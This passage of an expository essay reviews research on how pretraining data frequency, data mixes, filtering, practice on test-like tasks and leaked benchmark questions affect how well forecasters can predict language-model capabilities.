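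For a forecaster, the first comparison matters more than the second, and it is less discouraging. Models translated better from languages with more matching phrases in the corpus, even though they were not copying those phrases. The amount of text in a broad category may therefore predict a skill when the frequency of particular phrases does not. But the evidence is thin, since the translation result rests on six languages. The Pythia models also solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the researchers instead scored how closely the models' written reasoning resembled the reference solutions. Those scores are weak evidence about models that solve nearly all such problems.

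In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models at different stages of training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The corpus mentions France about three times as often, but Brazil is far larger. Early in training, models tended to choose whichever country the corpus mentioned more often. Next they favoured whichever came first, or last, in the question. Some models then learned to compare the areas.

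Changes to the training data controlled this sequence in models with 163 million parameters, which were trained on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating correct comparisons. The models never learned to compare areas when these sentences made up 0.01% of the data, but they did at 0.1%. When the text was also chosen to mention all the countries about equally often, the early preference for famous countries nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct method sooner.

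In this experiment, data clearly determined whether the skill appeared, but the useful measure was the amount of practice on the task. The frequency of each country's name mainly predicted early mistakes. Model size also mattered in OLMo-2, a family of larger open models the team studied, which were trained on ordinary text without the added sentences. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions never learned to compare areas, while the 13-billion version learned after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. A forecaster who knew every count but had seen only the two smaller models would have been surprised that the two larger ones learned the skill.

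A very simple rule can also make frequency irrelevant. Converting decades into years only requires adding a zero, and after eight worked examples GPT-J did it almost perfectly, with the same accuracy for common and rare numbers. When it converted years into months, which requires multiplying by 12, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was more than 50 points.

### Easier questions and missed paraphrases

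Frequent items may simply be easier. Kandpal's team checked this by measuring how well people answered the same kind of questions, and found that people did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. But these people had the necessary background text in front of them, so the check shows only that the rarer questions are not harder to understand, not whether the facts are equally easy to remember. The retraining test is more convincing because it compares two models on the same questions.

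Frequency can also be a clue to the right answer. Large countries tend to be mentioned more than small ones (the correlation in the OLMo-2 corpus is 0.62), so a model that always picks the more familiar name will often be right about which is larger. To distinguish this habit from an ability to compare the values, Chan and colleagues asked for the item with the lower value, such as the smaller country. The familiar name was then usually wrong, but an early version of the largest OLMo-2 model still favoured it in eight of nine such tasks.

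Biderman's team provides separate evidence that changing how often words appear in training data changes a model's behaviour. They repeated the last 7% of training with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, the 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from favouring the stereotyped answer to favouring the opposite. The test measures a bias rather than a skill, but only the pronouns had changed between the two runs.

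The counts are rough. Kandpal's team read 300 of the documents their software had selected and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were useless. The software can also miss useful documents. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model may work out a fact, or make an educated guess, from text that never states it. A page about Dante's exile from his native city could help a model connect him with Florence without naming the city. Random counting errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so frequency may matter somewhat more for recall than these studies suggest. Methods that estimate each document's influence on an answer can pick up some of the indirect evidence that counting misses.

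### Counting in someone else's corpus

An outsider can estimate how often a fact occurs in a secret corpus by counting it in a public one. Kandpal's team compared five text collections and found that questions with many relevant documents in one tended to have many in the others, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. For images, Udandarao and colleagues found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 across four datasets.

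Kandpal's team tried this substitution on GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI had not released. They counted documents in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages linked from Reddit, and scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's corpus. The estimates predicted which questions GPT-3 would answer correctly, much as the true counts did for open models. The researchers put this result in an appendix because they were unsure about the data, the models' exact sizes and whether OpenAI had trained the models further.

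If a public corpus gives nearly the same frequency ranking as the undisclosed training data, the secret counts add little to what a careful forecaster could already know, and disclosing them would explain only a small share of the surprises about ordinary facts. However, the rankings could match even if every public count were ten times too low, which would mean an error of 10 points on the BLOOM slope. Public counts are also least reliable for material that is rare on the public web, such as licensed textbooks, commissioned exercises and synthetic text. For that material, a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without knowing it, and would have to ask the developer for the frequencies or try to infer them from the model's weights.

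## Checking whether the mix of data predicts a capability

How often a fact occurs in the training data helps predict whether a model will recall it, but such counts are a poor guide to skills such as arithmetic. For those, a forecaster could look instead at the data mix, which is the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. A developer could publish these proportions on a single page without releasing any of the training documents.

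Changing the data mix more than doubled the mathematics score in the Olmo 3 team's two midtraining experiments. But developers usually change the architecture, model size and training settings along with the data, so a forecaster also needs to know how much the mix matters compared with these other factors.

### Same loss on web text, different test results

An ordinary scaling law relates loss to computing power. A loss-to-loss law relates a model's loss on one body of text to its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used this form:

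L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on general text, such as web pages, and L_y is the loss on the correct answers to a test. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model could reach by training on a given corpus, and K and κ are constants fitted to models trained on that corpus.

In an invented example, E_x is 2, E_y is 1 and κ is 1. A model with a loss of 3.5 on web pages then has a test loss of 2.8 if K is 1.2, and 3.4 if K is 1.6. Two models can therefore predict web text equally well but differ in how well they answer questions.

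To find out what determines the curve, the researchers trained new models from scratch, changing one part of the training recipe at a time. They also used existing open models, and analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). More training moves a model along its curve towards lower losses. In this analysis, a change to the recipe matters if it puts the model on a different curve.

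The team varied the training data among three corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), and a version of the Pile without copyrighted text. They also varied the architecture between Llama, a transformer like most language models, and Mamba, which reads text by updating a running summary of what came before. Finally, they changed the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

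| What changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Training data | Large shift |
| Tokenizer | Minor shift |
| Architecture | Very slight shift |
| Model size, length of input, optimiser settings | Almost none |

The team varied the learning rate of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. They also varied the schedule for changing that rate and a penalty on large parameters. They tried another optimiser, Adam, but most of those runs failed to converge and they dropped them. The result therefore covers only the settings of one optimiser and doesn't show that the choice of optimiser is unimportant.

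The table gives the losses of six models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. The general-text column is an average over five collections of text, and the next column is an average over five tests. In HellaSwag, one of those tests, the model must pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Training data | Architecture | General text | Five tests | MMLU | HellaSwag |
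|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| The Pile (part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile (part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 had the same loss on general text, 3.58, but their average test losses differed by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changed the average test loss by at most 0.16.

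More than four fifths of that 0.74 comes from MMLU. On HellaSwag, the C4 model was slightly better. So the educational corpus made the model much better at academic questions but slightly worse at everyday scenes. This kind of uneven profile surprises a forecaster who knows only the general loss. The MMLU losses are noisy, though. A slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.52 instead of 2.24, still well below the equivalent C4 model's 5.56.

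To explain why data matters so much more than architecture, Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the common architectures have similar built-in tendencies, so models that minimise the same loss on the same text arrive at similar solutions. They leave the question open and mention one exception from other research. Loss relates differently to test performance in models that grow deeper during training, starting from a smaller model's layers.

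The finding is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Data Determines Loss-to-Loss Scaling Laws", might suggest. The curve shows what test loss to expect at a given general loss. How far along the curve a model gets still depends on computing power and on how efficiently the architecture uses it. Even if data determines the curve, computing power could therefore drive most of the progress from year to year. The team's models were also tiny by current standards and had no post-training.

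A published mix would also leave out how often each source repeats. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted this law to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of additional tokens from repeating or paraphrasing them. η is the value of an additional token relative to a fresh one, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. For repeated text, η fell as repetitions increased, and fell faster in larger models. If code makes up 10% of the training tokens, that code could all be fresh or could be a much smaller collection repeated many times, and the model would learn less from the smaller collection.

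### Which documents help a model to reason

A mix describes broad categories. Data attribution goes to the other extreme and estimates how much each document influenced a particular answer. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an approximation called an influence function:

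influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x,θ)

In this formula, θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x,θ) for its loss on document x, and f(θ) for the log-probability it gives to the answer. ∇ marks a gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly. H is a matrix that describes how the overall training loss curves around the current parameters. −H⁻¹·∇L(x,θ) estimates how the parameters would move if document x counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f(θ)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive result means the document made the answer more likely.

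Even with this approximation, ranking an entire pretraining corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model. The researchers therefore sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, 2.5 billion tokens in total, from the training data shared by two models made by Cohere. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. Each model's reasoning questions covered two of three types of problem: two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations. The team chose types that the model could solve at least 80% of the time, and measured a document's influence on the whole written solution, not just the final number.

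The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample.

A document that influenced the solution of one problem usually had a similar influence on others of the same type, such as slope problems with different numbers. This held for three of the four combinations of model and task, but not for factual questions. The 100 or so most influential documents for a slope problem repeatedly included code or mathematics that showed how to calculate a slope. Each document also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

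The evidence is indirect. Influence functions estimate changes in probability, and the researchers had to simplify the calculation heavily for models of this size. To check the estimates, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell much more than when they removed documents at random. They could not repeat this check on pretraining data. The three kinds of problem are also easy for current models.

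If the result holds more widely, it explains why a list of sources is a weak guide to reasoning ability. A forecaster could check whether the data states that Everest is 29,029 feet tall. But the documents that teach a model about slopes might be graphics programs, physics exercises or surveying manuals, and an inventory would not show that they have this in common. Many documents each contribute a little, so no single source is decisive. Code was heavily over-represented among the documents that helped most with reasoning, but also among those that most reduced the probability of the model's solution. A forecaster who learned only that a developer had added code could not tell which effect would be larger.

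However, the result weakens the case that secret data causes surprises about reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found that the total influence of a random sample of documents varied less for reasoning than for facts. Any large and varied corpus is therefore likely to contain enough examples of common procedures, and an outsider can assume that every leading developer has them. Secrecy would matter more if a developer had collected unusually many examples of a procedure that is rare on the web.

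The effects of training data can be unclear even when the data is fully described. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers on meaningless sequences generated by simple rules, then on tasks such as sorting and addition. Models that had first learned to remove duplicates from a list reached 93.5% on sorting but only 44.6% on addition with the digits reversed. Models that had first learned to predict a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones that changes by a fixed rule, reached 76.9% on sorting and 91.0% on reversed addition.

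Some of the effects would be very hard to guess. Learning to match nested brackets helped models retrieve an item from a long input, but learning to match brackets that were not properly nested did not. The researchers could not explain this, even though they knew everything about the data, which a few lines of code had generated. Most of the experiments used models with only two layers, so the same data may not help with the same skills in larger models.

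### Taking data out

The most direct evidence that a kind of data produced an ability comes from training a model without that data, as Kandpal's team did when studying factual knowledge.

In an early case, Google's language model PaLM translated surprisingly well in 2022, although its developers had not deliberately given it translation examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) reported finding more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in its training data, covering at least 44 languages. When they trained smaller models without the bilingual text, those models translated substantially worse, but the effect shrank with model size.

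PaLM's ability to translate looks much less surprising after that search. An outsider who knew the proportion of each language in the training data could have made a reasonable guess about which languages PaLM had learned to translate, because the amount of bilingual text for a language closely followed the amount of monolingual text in it. A list of sources would have been less useful, because it would not have revealed the translations scattered through ordinary text.

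*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a pretraining corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models knew far less about the subject than unfiltered models but performed as well on unrelated tests. The missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. But when the researchers supplied the relevant information in the prompt, the models could use it. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to reason about them largely intact, which fits the difference Ruis's team found between factual and reasoning questions.

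The Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran a comparison on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It offered the model through its own apps in October 2026 and planned to make the weights downloadable by November 4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced the model's growing ability to hack software to security-related material in its midtraining data and to security tasks among its reinforcement learning environments. Moonshot removed both before the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

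The company then tested versions trained with and without the removed material. In each task, the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw and run code of its own choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the score of the previous model, Kimi K3.

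| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released, without the security material | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material | 90.5% |

The new model gained 57.2 points over K3 with the security material and 47.7 points without it. The removed data therefore accounts for 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the gain.

The share of squared error explained is larger. Suppose a forecaster expected the full version of K3.1 Pro to score the same as K3, and so missed by 57.2 points. If information about the security material led them to raise the forecast by 9.5 points, the miss would fall to 47.7 points and the squared error would fall from about 3,272 to 2,275, so the information would explain 30% of the squared error. This only illustrates how the two measures differ, because few forecasters would have expected no progress at all, and fewer would have translated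 a description of the data into exactly the right number of points.

Data may explain more than a sixth of the improvement. The general coding tasks that Moonshot kept are also data, and the company hasn't published their contents or how much computing power it used for the extra reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it presumably inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The filter may also have missed some security material. And the two kinds of data probably overlap in what they teach, so removing the security tasks might have made a bigger difference if Moonshot had removed the general coding tasks first.

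Percentage points also understate changes near the top of a scale. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%.

The result still counts against predicting hacking ability from the presence of hacking data. A forecaster who learned that Moonshot had removed this material could reasonably have expected little improvement on K3, and that forecast would have been almost 48 points too low. Maier notes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. Writing an exploit draws on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding errors and testing a fix, which a model can practise without seeing an attack.

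This probably helps explain why filtering worked so much better for biology. An isolated fact about a pathogen is hard to infer from other text, but a model can build a skill from related skills. The experiments also differ in other ways. O'Brien's team filtered the corpus before pretraining a small model, while Moonshot removed data only from the later training stages of a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. Filtering the whole corpus might have reduced K3.1 Pro's score much further.

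### Abilities that arrive in a similar order

Models trained on different data mixes develop in much the same way in several respects, which suggests that the mix is not the main thing that determines what they can do.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with three architectures and up to 12 billion parameters, trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText. Early in training, the probability a model gave to a word followed how common the word was. Later it followed how often the word came after the previous one, and later still how often it completed longer phrases. All the models went through these phases in the same order. Word and phrase frequency, together with a measure of similarity in meaning, accounted for up to 98% of the variation in the models'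 predictions.

The data still determined what each model predicted. The researchers counted phrases in each model's training corpus, so two models in the same phase could make different predictions because their corpora contained different phrases. The study measured predictions of single words, which are very different from the abilities that benchmarks test.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied a specific mechanism. An induction head is a part of the model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model to continue a later "Ada" with "Lovelace". The researchers could predict when these heads would appear from two training settings:

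N = T·B^0.63·C^0.38

The model reads about 55% more tokens before the heads appear if it processes twice as many text sequences before each parameter update, and about 30% more if each sequence is twice as long. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

The formula does not include the data mix or its subject matter, but the data did affect whether induction heads formed properly. When the team selected text so that only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of words, no induction heads formed. With more repetition, the heads became stronger but did not appear noticeably earlier. Long passages of ordinary text contain plenty of repetition, so a forecaster could expect induction heads without seeing a developer's corpus.

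*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence closest to real abilities. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that combined them, such as translating a word and putting it in capitals. They tested checkpoints of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task.

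The models learned the abilities in a similar order. Copying came first, then simple changes to words and letters, then tasks that needed knowledge, such as translation, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task no earlier than its component tasks.

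Amber and Crystal make a good test of the data mix because both have 7 billion parameters and come from the same project, but Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal's data emphasised code. Their rank correlation was 0.87. The smallest and largest OLMo-2 models in the study, which differ thirteenfold in size, had a correlation of only 0.72. In this comparison, the difference in size changed the ranking more than a very different data mix did.

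The agreement depends on how the researchers define when an ability appears. When they used the point at which a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They reasonably argue that this measure is misleading, because a weak model can reach 80% of a low best score early without being able to do the task. But with the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place, and if most models fail the same tasks, that alone will raise the correlation.

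A common order is also compatible with the large effects of data in the Llama and Mamba experiments. Models trained on C4 and FineWeb-Edu can both learn to copy before they learn to add, yet the C4 model can still have a much higher loss on academic questions. Open models are enough to establish the order, and a forecaster can use it to get a reasonable idea of which simple ability will come next, but not of how soon it will come or how good the model will eventually be.

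Liu and colleagues also studied only the first trillion tokens of pretraining, so their results do not cover midtraining or reinforcement learning. If a developer trains a model intensively on one kind of task, that ability could easily appear earlier than it does in the common order, which would surprise a forecaster relying on that order.

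## Separating practice on the tested task from general progress

A developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Examples include adding question-and-answer exercises to the pretraining text and, less obviously, choosing whichever data mix gives the best benchmark scores. This differs from contamination, which is training on the benchmark's own questions. The researchers regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

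Their study comes closest to measuring the share of a surprise that training data explains. It compares models that used the same amount of computing power, which rules out the most important rival explanation, differences in computing power.

### Newer models score higher for the same computing power

The team tested 56 base models (models without post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023 because developers began reporting practice on benchmark-like tasks around then. Qwen 1.5's developers put instruction data (requests paired with good responses) into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixes by testing many candidates on benchmarks.

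The researchers estimated computing power as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters but trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³, so the two count as near equals. The team then fitted this equation to the scores on MMLU (academic knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

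A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C its computing power, and r the score a model would get by guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options. The constant c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise above guessing, and the max(0, …) keeps the computing-power term at zero below that value. α is the gain in accuracy for each unit of log C above c. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal computing power.

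With invented values of 0.2 for α and 22 for c, and base-10 logarithms, an older model trained with 10²³ operations would score 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 on MMLU. If θ is 0.07, a newer model trained with the same number of operations would score 0.52.

The fitted θ was 0.073 on MMLU and 0.191 on GSM8K. A forecaster who fitted the curve to the older models would therefore have underestimated the newer ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 gave gaps of 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and about 15 to 16 on GSM8K.

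### Giving every model the same practice

Most developers hadn't published their training data, so the researchers could not measure how much practice each model had already had. Instead, they gave all 56 models the same additional practice, enough that earlier differences should no longer matter. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing gained more than 10 points.

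After this practice, the gap between newer and older models was half a point on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant.

The team also recreated the gap using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the practice data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies were ahead by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had been. The researchers had expected this larger lead, since not every newer model will have been trained on such data. Further practice for both groups reduced the gap to 0.6 points.

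These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the surprise is explained by training on the test task. A forecaster who knew that developers had started this training, and who used the fine-tuned older models to predict its effect, would have expected newer models to gain 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The actual gains were 7.3 and 19.1. The average error would have fallen from 7.3 points to 1.3 on MMLU and from 19.1 to 3.2 on GSM8K, a reduction of about 97% in squared error on both tests.

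This result is close to a best case for the theory that data explains surprises. It describes the average gap between two groups of models, and a forecast for a single model would still have been wrong by more. The forecaster would also have needed to know that nearly all the newer models had been trained for the tested task, and roughly how much. The researchers picked their cutoff by reading developers' reports, so some of this information was already public, and part of the 97% does not depend on secret data.

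A second experiment changed the question format instead of fine-tuning the models. ARC (a set of grade-school science questions) and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, in which the tester compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer and takes the highest. MMLU instead lists four options and asks for a letter. With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones on ARC (0.1 points) or HellaSwag (1.2 points). When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the advantage grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Using cloze scoring on MMLU cut newer models' advantage from 6.8 points to 0.8.

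Newer models had therefore become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more. The result is also evidence that leaked questions were not the main cause of the improvement, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done better in both formats.

### Whether the remedy hides real progress

Equal scores after fine-tuning do not prove that the models were equally able before it. Newer models might have been better at mathematical reasoning, and 600,000 examples might have taught the older models the same skill, closing the gap even though the improvement was real. This possibility hardly affects whether data explains the surprise, since data would have produced the skill in both groups, but it is a strong objection to calling the improvement an illusion. For MMLU, the cloze results suggest that the gain was mostly in test-taking. GSM8K had no comparable check, so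 some of its 19 points may well be a real gain in mathematics.

Fine-tuning at first lowered the scores of Qwen 2 and four other newer models, so the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for them. Poor settings could still have hidden an advantage in the newer models. To test this, the researchers tried five learning rates on the multiple-choice data, gave each newer model its best one, and kept the older models' settings unchanged. The gap between newer and older models on MMLU was still only half a point.

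Newer models may still have a modest advantage that practice does not explain, even though the gap was not significant. In a separate regression, the estimate of this advantage on GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a true advantage of up to about 6 points. On MMLU the estimate was −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is compatible with an advantage of only up to about 1.4 points.

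Harder benchmarks gave less tidy results. The team reused the models it had already fine-tuned, without collecting new practice data.

| Benchmark | Content | Gap before practice (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | 1.5 | 0.0 |
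| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest problems in MATH | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 remained statistically significant. One possible reason is that the practice didn't match the test. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. But harder tests may also measure real progress that easier ones don't, and the study can't rule that out.

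The models are old and small by current standards. The newest dates from June 2024, before developers widely used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Because the comparison holds computing power constant, it cannot explain surprises that came from larger training runs. The remedy also requires practice data that outsiders can get. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for training on proprietary task data, which the leading companies now buy from experts, could be difficult.

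### Emergence fades with practice

Scoring rules and chance do not explain every sudden jump in ability. The jump on MMLU persisted when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the probability a model gives each answer, but giving the models practice on the task removed most of it.

Before practice, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until training used about 10²² operations, roughly the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of the 410-million-parameter version. Scores also followed computing power more closely, with a straight line against its logarithm explaining 95% of the variation, up from 63% before practice. On GSM8K, 320,000 practice examples raised that share from 52% to 86%.

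Much of the apparent suddenness therefore arose because small models had some of the relevant knowledge but couldn't use it in the test's format. Without any disclosure from developers, a forecaster can fine-tune small open models on a task and extrapolate from their scores to predict what a larger model could do after similar training. This method doesn't predict whether a particular developer will train its model on the task, which is often secret.

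### Later tests of the same idea

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the remedy by fine-tuning each of 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They ranked the models on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning.

They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the proportion of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions, had ranked models very differently from the other benchmarks,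 but its average τ with them rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

A single underlying factor, in effect a general ranking of the models, accounted for 70% of the variation in their scores before practice and 86% afterwards. The remainder fell from 30% to 14%, so differences in preparation seem to have caused about half of the unevenness that can make a model's profile of skills surprising.

Fine-tuning could have created this order, so the researchers checked whether it already existed. They measured how well each model, before this fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. Among base models, the resulting ranking agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). Agreement was weaker among instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

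None of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. The greatest limitation is that some commercial providers don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models, so outsiders can't fully apply the remedy to the systems that surprise forecasters most.

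Results also depend on the practice data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples and found that its accuracy on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points. In their alternative, the model first practises on a single problem with a known answer. It then attempts the test questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewards it for giving its own most common answer. The model never sees the correct answers to those questions, so any improvement must come largely from what it could already do.

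They applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The published scores of the fine-tuned versions were 27 points higher on average. After the procedure, the difference almost disappeared, but a version trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. Practice may therefore explain most of the gain from some training recipes but not from others. The base model already specialized in mathematics, and a general model would probably have had less hidden ability for the procedure to bring out.

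A small amount of practice can still make a large difference on current agent tasks, in which a model works with software over many steps. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 2,852 recordings of another model solving tasks through a computer's command line. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose by 14.2 points. The team had checked the practice data for overlap with the benchmarks. The model's pass rate on AutomationBench, which tests workplace automation, also rose by 11.7 points, so it had learned more than the format of one test.

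### Leaked questions

Contamination gives a model the answers to particular questions, while practice on the task prepares it for questions it has never seen. The two can be hard to distinguish when practice material closely imitates a test, and developers differ on how much overlap to allow. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) notes that the developers of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe, excluded a training dataset if it overlapped with more than 2% of their evaluation questions.

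Someone with the training data can search it for test questions, although paraphrases are easy to miss. Without the data, researchers can check whether the model's loss on the test is suspiciously low, whether it can complete a question from the first half, or whether its score drops on newly written questions of the same kind. Each of these results can have other causes. A predictable question has a low loss even if the model has never seen it, and the new questions may be harder.

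*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a more convincing method. The researchers gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models then produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in an original solution. The researchers counted a leak only if the whole question and its reference answer matched, but this rule still produced some false alarms. All four models appeared to leak about 13% of WinoGrande, whose questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can produce one by slightly altering the other.

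The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 1.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 16.6 |

The last column overstates the effect of the detected leaks, because a model could have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91% to 17% in that column, and a model this strong on other tests can surely solve more school mathematics than that. But the strict matching rule misses paraphrased leaks.

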